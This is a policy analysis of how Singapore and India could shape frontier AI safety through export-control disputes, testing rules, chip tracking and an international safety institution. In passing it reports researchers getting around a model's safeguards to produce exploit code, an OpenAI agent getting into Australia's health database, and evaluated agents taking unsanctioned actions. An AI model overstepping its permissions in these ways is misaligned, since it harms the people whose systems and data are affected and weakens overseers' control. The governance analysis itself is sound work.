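The companies' regional offices are probably more useful. In May, OpenAI committed more than S$300 million to a partnership with Singapore, Nvidia announced a research laboratory, and Google expanded its work with the government, according to IMDA's *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026). Officials can attach requests to such partnerships and build relationships that help in an emergency. OpenAI's agreement, however, covers applied AI, talent and wider access. Singapore could ask for prompt incident reports when it next renews or expands a deal, but asking for much more would risk losing the next office to Tokyo or Seoul.

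Tiong wants AI companies to open development offices rather than mostly sales offices. His reason is jobs, but development offices would also help with safety, since engineers are more likely than salespeople to know how a model behaves.

### The cut-off of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity organisations. Three days later, the company received an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued the order under its export control powers.

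The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6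 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

Allies had very little influence while the order was in force. At the G7 summit that week, Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused, although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch. Narendra Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. Emmanuel Macron warned that France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight. No public evidence shows that these appeals and warnings shortened the cut-off. Some news outlets said that criticism from American industry and fear of losing ground to foreign competitors mattered more.

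A future cut-off could last longer if it spared Americans. In June, American customers also lost access, which gave them reason to complain. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If developers build such controls, Washington could cut off foreigners while Americans keep their access.

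#### How India and Singapore responded

The day before the order, TCS had announced that it would give Claude to 50,000 employees. Mohandas Pai, a technology investor, called for a sovereign AI fund of Rs 50,000 crore (about $5 billion) a year, roughly 24 times the average annual budget of the IndiaAI Mission. Sridhar Vembu, who founded the software company Zoho, wanted India to use smaller, open models, including Chinese ones. Indian IT companies would need open-source alternatives and systems that can switch between models, according to HFS Research's *Anthropic pulling the plug will push Indian IT firms to adopt model-agnostic* (2026). This approach is much cheaper than Pai's plan and would work sooner.

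Singapore's government was calmer. MDDI (2026) told Parliament in July that frontier models help with advanced research and cybersecurity, but that other capable models already meet most needs. It planned to use several providers and to be "realistic" about export controls. This approach is sensible for a company that wants a chatbot, but less reassuring for cyber defence, where a hospital may need the newest model to find flaws in its systems before an attacker does. Using several American providers would also not help if the US government restricted them all.

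### Chip controls and the Singapore server case

American export controls can apply to chips made and sold outside the United States. They can cover an advanced processor that Nvidia designs in California, a factory in Taiwan makes and a company in Singapore resells. The seller may need an American licence, depending on the chip, the destination and the final user.

The Biden administration's short-lived limits on chip exports would have exempted 18 close partners, but not India or Singapore. The Next Web reported that the US government has since worked on closing loopholes that let Chinese companies get chips and models through overseas subsidiaries. Every large data centre planned in India depends on chips that the US government could delay, so the data centres give India less leverage.

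Singapore matters to these controls because many companies buy chips through it. In Nvidia's accounts for the year to January 2025, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue, but less than 2% came from products that Nvidia shipped there. Most of that gap is ordinary business, since multinationals often handle purchases through a Singapore office, but the practice can make the final user harder to trace.

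In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips subject to American controls. Prosecutors alleged that the men misled suppliers about where the servers would end up. K. Shanmugam, then the home affairs minister, said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. The transactions involved about US$390 million.

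Singapore charged the men under its own fraud law, not American export law. The government held that it had no duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls, but would not let companies use Singapore to deceive suppliers. This distinction helps it work with the United States without openly taking sides against China.

The case also shows that Singapore can offer help with enforcement. American officials can't search a warehouse in Singapore or question a company's directors there, so they need local police and customs officers. If governments ever agreed to track large collections of AI chips, they would need the same help. But Singapore could not easily threaten to withhold it, because Washington could respond by restricting chip sales to Singapore.

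### What Pax Silica members accept

The American-led Pax Silica has a non-binding founding declaration and covers supply chains from minerals and chips to data centres. Its signatories seek to build trusted information networks, including fibre-optic cables and data centres (Ng, 2025, *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*). They also aim to protect the technologies AI depends on and reduce "coercive dependencies" (India's World, *India Joins Pax Silica*). In practice, members accept some pressure to choose American or allied suppliers over Chinese ones.

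The group had 11 members by late February 2026, according to CIOL, an Indian technology outlet.

| Joined | Countries |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea |
| January 2026 | Greece, Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| 20 February 2026 | India |

India joined Pax Silica, a US-led pact on supply chain security, sooner than expected, according to *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026). Bloomberg's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) described this as another sign that India and the United States were repairing relations after a difficult year.

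Membership protected no one in June, since the order covered citizens of all ten partner countries. India's government later said that Washington had promised it continued access, but that promise has not yet been tested in a dispute. Members might still get chips more easily, and they can object from inside the group. In return, they give up some of their ability to turn to China, the main alternative that could make Washington worry about losing them. Washington reportedly plans to exclude countries that join WAICO, which would make the choice between Washington and China even starker.

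### If India required an independent safety test

Suppose India required an independent test before a company with more than 10 million Indian users could offer a new frontier model there. Testers would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether its safeguards held. India's own institute can't run these tests yet, so the government would accept a report from an approved foreign institute, such as Britain's. Models already on sale would stay available.

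#### The developer

There is good evidence that a leading developer could accept the test itself. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had the US government, Britain's institute and private groups test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch. The company also said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process.

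A single country has also gotten an AI company to change its practices. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check. These changes were easy for OpenAI to make, though, and Italy could rely on EU law.

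Most leading developers would therefore probably comply if India accepted tests they already run and promised a decision within, say, 30 days. They would resist giving an unreleased model to a new Indian laboratory with no security record. If India required this, they would probably launch late there rather than leave.

AI companies would also lobby. When India cut the time for removing objectionable content to three hours, a Meta executive complained about possible misuse and the difficulty of checking the government's objections, according to The Federal's *India's AI governance guidelines promise ambitious vision, but uneven road ahead*. The Federal also described a more worrying precedent from aviation. IndiGo, which carries 65% of India's air passengers, grounded more than 5,000 flights in December 2025 when it had to follow rules on pilots' working hours that the government had announced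 almost two years earlier. The regulator then gave it a temporary exemption. An AI company that many banks and hospitals relied on could put the government in a similar position. Blocking only new models would reduce that risk, because nobody would lose a service they already had.

#### Washington

Trump told the UN in September that he would "only encourage super intelligence… not rein it in", according to The Indian Express. In August 2025 he had threatened countries with tariffs and limits on chip exports if he considered their digital taxes or rules unfair to American technology companies. India had already abolished a 6% tax on online advertising that April, while seeking a trade deal with the United States.

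Washington would therefore probably object, and might threaten tariffs or slower chip deliveries if the test delayed American products but not Indian ones. It would have more trouble arguing that testing itself is unreasonable, since it got Anthropic to promise early access and testing after the June dispute. India could strengthen its case by applying the same threshold to Sarvam and Chinese companies.

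The US government could also stop the test without using trade measures. Indian testers would be foreign nationals, as Britain's are, so another order like June's would make it illegal for the developer to give them the model. India could then accept a US government test instead, which would keep the market open but leave India relying on Washington's judgement.

#### Indian businesses

Indian companies would probably tolerate a wait of a few weeks but not several months. TCS is giving staff in 56 countries access to Claude, so employees in London might get a new model while their colleagues in Mumbai waited. Competitors abroad would not have to wait. The companies most affected would press for exemptions, while those that had prepared to switch models after June would cope better.

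Some would turn to open-weight Chinese models, which they can download whether or not anyone has tested them, and that would be bad for safety. India could require cloud providers to host only tested versions of the most capable open models, but it couldn't stop a determined company from running one on its own computers.

So India could probably make a modest version of this rule work. The rule would do less about catastrophic risk than its name suggests, because an attacker could use the model from another country and the test would not cover an internal model like the one in the Hugging Face incident. India could cover internal models by applying the condition to the company, so that a developer could sell new products in India only if it let outsiders examine how it contains its unreleased models. That condition would be much more valuable but also much harder to get.

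### If Singapore acted alone, or a group acted together

Singapore would have less leverage if it passed the same rule alone. A developer could leave such a small market until last and lose little. The companies' local offices and partnerships give them some reason to stay on good terms with Singapore, but Singapore could also lose those offices and partnerships. If developers held back new tools, Singapore's banks would have to do without them while banks in Hong Kong or Tokyo might not, although American companies already withhold some products from Hong Kong.

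Singapore would do better to set conditions for particular buyers. Its financial regulator could tell banks to use a new frontier model for sensitive work only after an independent test. Banks are good customers, and many run their regional operations from Singapore, so a developer might provide the test results to win their business. Everyone else in Singapore could still use the model. The rule would protect banks more than the rest of the world, but it would produce a test report that other governments could ask to see.

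A group of countries would influence the developer's decision most, especially if India added its users to those of the 28 countries that had backed the Finnish–Norwegian call by October. If all 29 countries required the same test, the developer would also need only one test instead of 29. The EU offers some evidence that a big market can persuade companies to cooperate. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed its voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, although Meta refused.

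The group would have to stop its members from undercutting it. To attract a new data centre, a government might let a developer launch early without the test, and both India and Singapore would be tempted to do so. Members could reduce that temptation by recognising each other's test reports and publishing any exemptions.

The US government would find it harder to punish 29 countries than one, though it could still single out those that most needed American chips or military protection. It could also still forbid American companies to let foreigners test their models. The group could not override such a ban. It could respond by keeping untested models out of its markets, but this would hurt its own businesses for as long as the dispute lasted.

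## What could Singapore and India do in an international AI safety institution?

Singapore could almost immediately help an international AI safety institution with testing methods, incident reporting and technical meetings. India could train officials from poorer countries and make the institution harder to dismiss as Western-dominated. Neither country could inspect a frontier developer or make the United States and China take part, so their usefulness depends heavily on the kind of institution governments build.

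### Five designs

Most proposals for an international AI safety institution draw on existing institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys these proposals and raises the possibility that AI will have several overlapping bodies rather than one.

| Design | Usual model | Main job | Position for AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | The UN's climate panel | Assess evidence | Exists at the UN |
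| Network of testing institutes | None | Develop and compare tests | Exists, without power over developers |
| Standards body | The UN's civil aviation agency | Agree rules that national regulators enforce | Proposed |
| Inspectorate | The IAEA | Check that countries and companies keep commitments | Proposed |
| Coalition of middle powers | CERN, in some versions | Start work without waiting for the United States and China | Partly exists, through the Finnish–Norwegian call |

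Group size matters for several of these designs. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, cites a finding by the researcher Fort that small groups of safety institutes respond faster and have more expertise, while larger ones have more legitimacy. Singapore fits best in a small technical group and India in a large political one.

#### The aviation comparison

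On 17 September 2026, Josephine Teo wrote that AI would eventually need safety arrangements like those in civil aviation, where thousands of standards cover how companies build aircraft and run airports (The Straits Times, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*).

She had given a more detailed version in New Delhi in February, recorded in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). An Airbus A380 creates such a blast on take-off that the next aircraft has to wait longer. Air traffic managers can't guess the safe gap, so they need research, tests and simulations, including for tropical thunderstorms. If every country chose a different gap, airlines would have trouble complying.

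The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) exists partly to solve that last problem. Governments agree on standards through ICAO, and each country's own regulator enforces them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also highlights how aviation and shipping bodies investigate accidents. After a plane crash, the country where it happened normally leads the investigation, and the country that designed the aircraft can take part. A similar rule for AI would have put Australia in charge of investigating how an OpenAI agent got into its health database. This rule is probably the most useful part of the aviation model for countries without a frontier developer.

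The Independent Singapore's *Amid global calls for AI slowdown, Minister Josephine Teo shares her take* reports that one reader told Teo AI is not an aeroplane, because aircraft have clear engineering limits while an AI system's behaviour can change with training and use. A bigger difference is probably that aviation became safe by learning from crashes, most of which killed no more than a few hundred people. Governments can't plan to learn about loss of control over AI by letting it happen. Developers also replace their AI models within months, whereas airliner designs stay in service for decades.

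The comparison with aviation also supports stricter rules than Singapore has. An aircraft normally needs a regulator's certification before an airline can carry passengers in it, but AI Verify and the model frameworks, which Teo cited as examples of Singapore's progress, are voluntary.

#### An inspectorate

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency for safeguards and monitoring, and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also proposes that the United States lead an allied project to train frontier models. The paper acknowledges that governments will not move directly to this arrangement. India would probably object to this design more than to any other, because it includes an agreement modelled on a treaty India has always refused to sign and a project led by a single power.

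*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty whose executive council would at first include only the United States and China. States with significant power or particular leverage over AI development might join later. Singapore and India would probably come after the Netherlands, which makes machines used to produce AI chips, and South Korea, which makes the memory those chips need.

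#### A coalition of middle powers

Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore and Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton served on the UN's AI advisory body. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) propose an agency that would maintain evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build expertise, and give them a trusted place to share information on frontier risks. The agency would not license every model. They want willing countries to start without the United States and China, though they expect both to be indispensable later.

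Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argues that AI middle powers can't constrain frontier developers and should concentrate on how people deploy AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out this argument and then examines the rules these jurisdictions have written. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and none outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

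Those findings support Leicht's view of what middle powers have done so far. But Schwab and colleagues also think these states can build the institutions and procedures that support an agreement, even if none of them alone could write a treaty that binds the developers. Chesterman and Hall's agency would mostly play this supporting role. Its main weakness is that a group of countries with voluntary rules at home might never seek stronger ones abroad.

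#### The Manchester Compact

Britain has a more immediate plan. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI and made it the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
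- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham wants G20 members to sign at a summit in November 2027 (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026), but he has acknowledged that waiting until then would be too slow (*UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

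The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes the compact more ambitious than the Finnish–Norwegian call but also easier to block, because G20 leaders normally agree texts by consensus. In September, Donald Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which came out of a G20 meeting in North Carolina that month, presents AI mainly as a source of productivity and industrial growth.

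In early December, less than a week after the proposal was made, there was no sign yet of a response from India, and Singapore's position was also unclear. India could easily support the compact, because Narendra Modi asked the G20 for something similar in 2025, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *Indian PM Seeks Global AI Pact at G20*. Burnham's main addition to Modi's request is independent checking. Singapore is not a G20 member, though hosts have often invited it as a guest, and it endorsed similar ideas when it signed the Finnish–Norwegian call.

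Burnham also offered to share the expertise of Britain's institute with other countries. India should accept whatever happens to the compact, since borrowing methods and staff is probably the quickest way to get its own institute working.

### The roles that analysts propose

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) makes the most developed argument for a role for Singapore and India. Nobody can fully explain how a large model produces its answers, and rival powers can't easily check each other's claims about AI. Tran argues that trust therefore shifts to procedures such as audits and certification, which gives influence to countries that rivals find credible. Singapore could supply these procedures, while India could change what countries think AI governance is for, as Tran believes it did at the 2023 G20 summit by emphasising development and inclusion.

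Tran explains well why both countries are listened to, but overstates what they can certify. An auditor needs access to the models it audits, and neither country has a right to see unreleased ones. Tran also says India has credible frameworks for certification, although the country's safety institute was still not running in late 2026.

Chesterman and Hall briefly name both countries among the states with the interest and capacity to start an agency. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, puts European countries at the centre of a coalition, with important roles for Australia, Canada and Japan. He thinks India has potential but that its influence "remains to be seen", and he doesn't name Singapore.

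Dataquest's *Why India may need a middle-power AI alliance to secure digital sovereignty* reported a proposal for India to pool money with other middle powers in a "CERN for AI" that would build a shared model. This would help safety by giving members a powerful model they could inspect freely, but it might also add another frontier developer to contain.

### Seven functions

#### Scientific assessment

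Singapore can already bring researchers together and contribute results from its language and agent tests. India could contribute evidence of how AI affects a very large and varied population. It could also ask the companies that promised in New Delhi to share usage data to include data on attempted misuse.

If they had more specialists, both countries could lend staff to the UN's scientific panel. They would struggle to assess models that companies use only internally, because their scientists would know little about those models beyond what the developers disclosed.

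#### Testing methods and standards

Singapore can contribute most by leading joint tests and helping write the detailed instructions that two institutes need to get comparable results. It has also started working with France's institute and has mapped its AI Verify framework, updated to cover generative AI, to the American risk framework, according to PR Newswire's *Singapore's MERaLiON, Southeast Asia's empathetic Large Language Model, Breaks New Ground* (2025). A standards body would need to do a lot of this matching between countries' requirements.

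India could start by testing safeguards in its own languages. It has a reason to ask companies for help because the language tests promised in the New Delhi commitments focus on the Global South, as Hindustan Times' *India, UK bet on sovereignty to define the AI race* noted.

Singapore could test models for dangerous cyber abilities, given a secure laboratory, expert hackers and access to the models before release. Neither Singapore nor India should lead on biological tests yet, because neither has shown that it can run them.

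#### Incident reporting

Singapore has a useful but little-noticed role in the Global Partnership on AI, which it was co-chairing with South Korea in February 2026. The partnership has a common framework for reporting incidents, and the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, said in New Delhi that this could grow into an international response centre. The centre would pass alerts between governments and developers, and companies would not face penalties for reporting in good faith. Singapore could run Lawrence Wong's proposed pilot through this framework instead of creating another reporting form.

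India's cyber response team, CERT-In, already receives compulsory reports of cyber incidents from a very large number of organisations. It could mark the reports that seem to involve AI agents and share summaries with other countries.

Both governments could do more by passing laws that require AI developers to report incidents affecting people in their countries. Schwab and colleagues found that reporting duties in their sample currently run mostly through channels built for other purposes, and fall on organisations that use AI rather than those that develop it. Neither Singapore nor India would hear about an AI system's escape inside an American laboratory unless the company or the US government told them.

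#### Verification

Both countries could inspect data centres in their territory, and Singapore could help trace shipments of advanced chips. They would need laws that let inspectors see logs and customer records. Such monitoring would be useful in a treaty that limited large training runs, because it would make a run harder to hide abroad.

Singapore and India could also supply inspectors. The United States and China might each accept a Singaporean inspector more readily than one from the other's government. China would probably be less willing to admit Indian inspectors because of its border dispute with India. But no outside inspector can enter an American or Chinese laboratory without the host government's consent, and the draft treaty on superintelligence relies heavily on the United States and China checking each other.

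#### Convening states, and Singapore as a neutral host

Singapore can host American and Chinese experts together. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei took part in its 2026 scientific exchange. Such meetings may become harder to arrange. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China rejected the accusation, but an American company's lawyers might now hesitate to let staff attend a meeting with Alibaba.

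The evidence is much weaker for governments. No US federal agency was on the list for either scientific exchange. Singapore hosted the meeting between the leaders of China and Taiwan in 2015 and Trump's meeting with Kim Jong Un in 2018, so rivals trust it to run a sensitive event. But in both cases the two sides had already decided to talk. American and Chinese officials have met about AI in New York, Washington and Shenzhen without a third country's help.

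Singapore also has competitors for the role of mediator, and it belongs to the American-led Pax Silica. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker. Geneva will host the next AI summit. When a moderator in New Delhi asked Teo whether Singapore could help keep scientific and safety channels open between the two powers, she talked about turning science into policy and did not offer to mediate.

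Singapore's best role is hosting the technical work that leaders don't have time for, such as agreeing on what an alert should contain. India is better at bringing developing countries together. It could take a threshold warning to BRICS, which includes China and Russia, but it can't compel the United States to attend meetings.

#### Capacity building

India has trained officials from other developing countries since the 1960s, and it has many engineers who could teach them to secure old computer systems. It could add a course on AI incidents fairly cheaply. Singapore's institute could teach officials to test AI models. In October it held a session with Anthropic that trained government and civil society experts to evaluate models, The Business Times reported.

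Singapore is too small to give in-depth training to officials from every member of the Forum of Small States. India is large enough, but its institute has not yet learned the methods it would need to teach. A joint programme would therefore make sense, with Singapore writing the technical material and India delivering much of the training.

#### Legitimacy, and what India's membership would add

India's supporters have a reasonable case for including it. Schwab and colleagues report that none of the 11 non-member states that helped negotiate the Council of Europe's legally binding 2024 AI convention was from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. India's membership would partly correct this lack of representation, since it has about a sixth of the world's people. According to Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), India also presents itself as an alternative to the United States and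 China for technology cooperation.

But other countries haven't asked India to represent them. Only 12 African states endorsed its summit declaration. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that the summit also drew criticism for corporate capture and for physically excluding civil society. If an institution included India but not Kenya, Brazil or Indonesia, most developing countries would still have no vote.

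India's membership would therefore help with legitimacy but would not be enough on its own. It would probably help most if India used its position to get seats for others, as it did for the African Union at the G20, and least if India joined on special terms like those that ended its nuclear dispute.

### When a model crosses a threshold

Suppose an institution has 30 members, including Singapore, India and Britain, but not the United States or China. The members have agreed that a model crosses the threshold for autonomous cyberattack if, working alone, it takes over a realistic, well-defended company network in at least three of ten attempts. An American developer then finds that its unreleased model succeeds in five of ten.

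In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed what Claude Mythos Preview could do and limited access to selected firms. The Straits Times reported that the US Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve called in bank chiefs, the European Central Bank sought to understand the risk, and Singapore's Cyber Security Agency told firms to patch their systems. These authorities reacted separately, without an agreed test or a shared plan.

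#### The first three days: notification

The developer tells the US government and, if it has promised to, the institution. The notice should cover what the model did, how the developer tested it, who can use it and how securely the developer stores it, but leave out the attack methods.

Singapore might hear about a strong test result directly from Anthropic, since their agreement covers incident response, according to CNA. But Anthropic hasn't promised to share information immediately, and a strong test result may not count as an incident. India would probably rely on the institution for this information.

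The process can stall as early as this step. The US government could forbid the company to share details with foreigners, much as it cut off foreign access to two models in June. A Chinese developer might tell only the Chinese government. The planned US–China channel may not help either. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that it would probably focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. That focus would exclude a model that has crossed a threshold but caused no such harm.

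#### The first two weeks: independent testing

If the institution asks for a second test, Britain's institute is the obvious choice to run it because, according to *Signals in the Noise*, no other independent body has achieved its level of access to developers. Singapore could check the method, review the logs and make sure that the testers ran enough attempts. India could send observers to learn, but it could not yet run the test.

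Containing a model during testing matters as much as scoring it. Schwab and colleagues report that Britain's institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action across ten evaluation runs. Testers should therefore work inside the developer's most secure facility rather than send copies of the model to several countries.

If the US government blocks foreign testers, the American institute could do the testing and publish a short verdict. Members would then have to decide whether to trust that verdict, and China would have little reason to trust it.

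#### The second week: convening states

The institution should call its members together before the second result arrives, because preparing for an attack takes time. Singapore could host the meeting and draft the technical questions. India could insist that non-members at risk get the same warning, and pass that warning to BRICS governments that might distrust a message from Britain.

Members could ask the developer to delay release and could threaten to keep the model out of their own markets. Only the US government could try to make the company stop using it internally. China would also want to know whether the American military had the model, and nobody in the meeting could give it a convincing answer.

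#### The third and fourth weeks: helping exposed countries

Singapore and India could do the most here without anyone's permission. If the developer lets trusted defenders use the model, they can find and fix flaws before attackers find them. Singapore could press for Southeast Asian hospitals and banks to be among those defenders, and send plain instructions to its neighbours' cyber agencies. India could send engineers to countries that have nobody to carry out the instructions.

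Singapore and India would have limited time, because open-weight models tend to catch up within a year and attackers could then download something similar. They would also depend on software makers, many of them American, to write the fixes. They could therefore reduce the damage considerably in some places, but would have almost no influence over the model that caused the alarm.

### Objections

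#### They have no frontier access

An institution can't rely on Singapore or India for pre-release testing or most verification if they have no access to the models. Access matters less for incident reporting, training and emergency help, which depend more on contacts and preparation. Expertise can also lead to access, since Britain's institute earned developers' trust partly by being useful to them. Singapore could try the same approach, but it would take years and the US government could still interrupt it.

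#### Their institutes are too small

India's small budget for AI safety is a serious problem. Its AI mission set aside about US$2.5 million for safety over five years, while the American institute gets about $10 million a year and the British one about eight times that. Singapore's institute is more capable than India's but still can't cover every risk. Both countries could specialise and share their results with others. A lack of authority may also limit their work, since Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample had the power to act on their own findings.

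#### They want to spread AI

Both governments want fast AI adoption, and Singapore also has money at stake. Its state investor GIC holds shares in Anthropic, which could be worth up to US$2 trillion when it goes public, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models*. If Singapore's institute reported a bad test result for an Anthropic model, the state could lose a lot of money.

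Excluding every country with an economic interest in AI would leave almost no members. In February, a British minister said that Britain and India could be the best places in the world for adopting AI, according to Eastern Eye's *UK and India can lead global AI adoption, says Kanishka Narayan*. Instead of excluding such countries, the institution could require members to declare their investments and have at least two countries test each model.

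Teo would add that people won't use technology they don't trust, so adoption and safety go together. This argument is strong for frequent, visible failures but weak for a rare catastrophe, because a product can be popular for years before the catastrophe happens.

#### They don't like to be bound

Singapore prefers voluntary rules, and India wants to stay free to build its own models. Before the New Delhi summit, the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA recommended voluntary but accountable mechanisms that suit India's strategic interests (*India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*). According to Digital Watch, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, took the opposing view that month, arguing that standards are strong only on paper if no agency can enforce them.

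This objection is the most damaging of the four because the two governments could answer it themselves. They could start by accepting small duties, such as reporting serious incidents within a fixed time and letting outsiders review the governments' own AI agents. Neither duty would stop an Indian start-up from building a model or drive a company out of Singapore. If the governments refuse even these, they will have trouble persuading an American or Chinese developer to accept much more.
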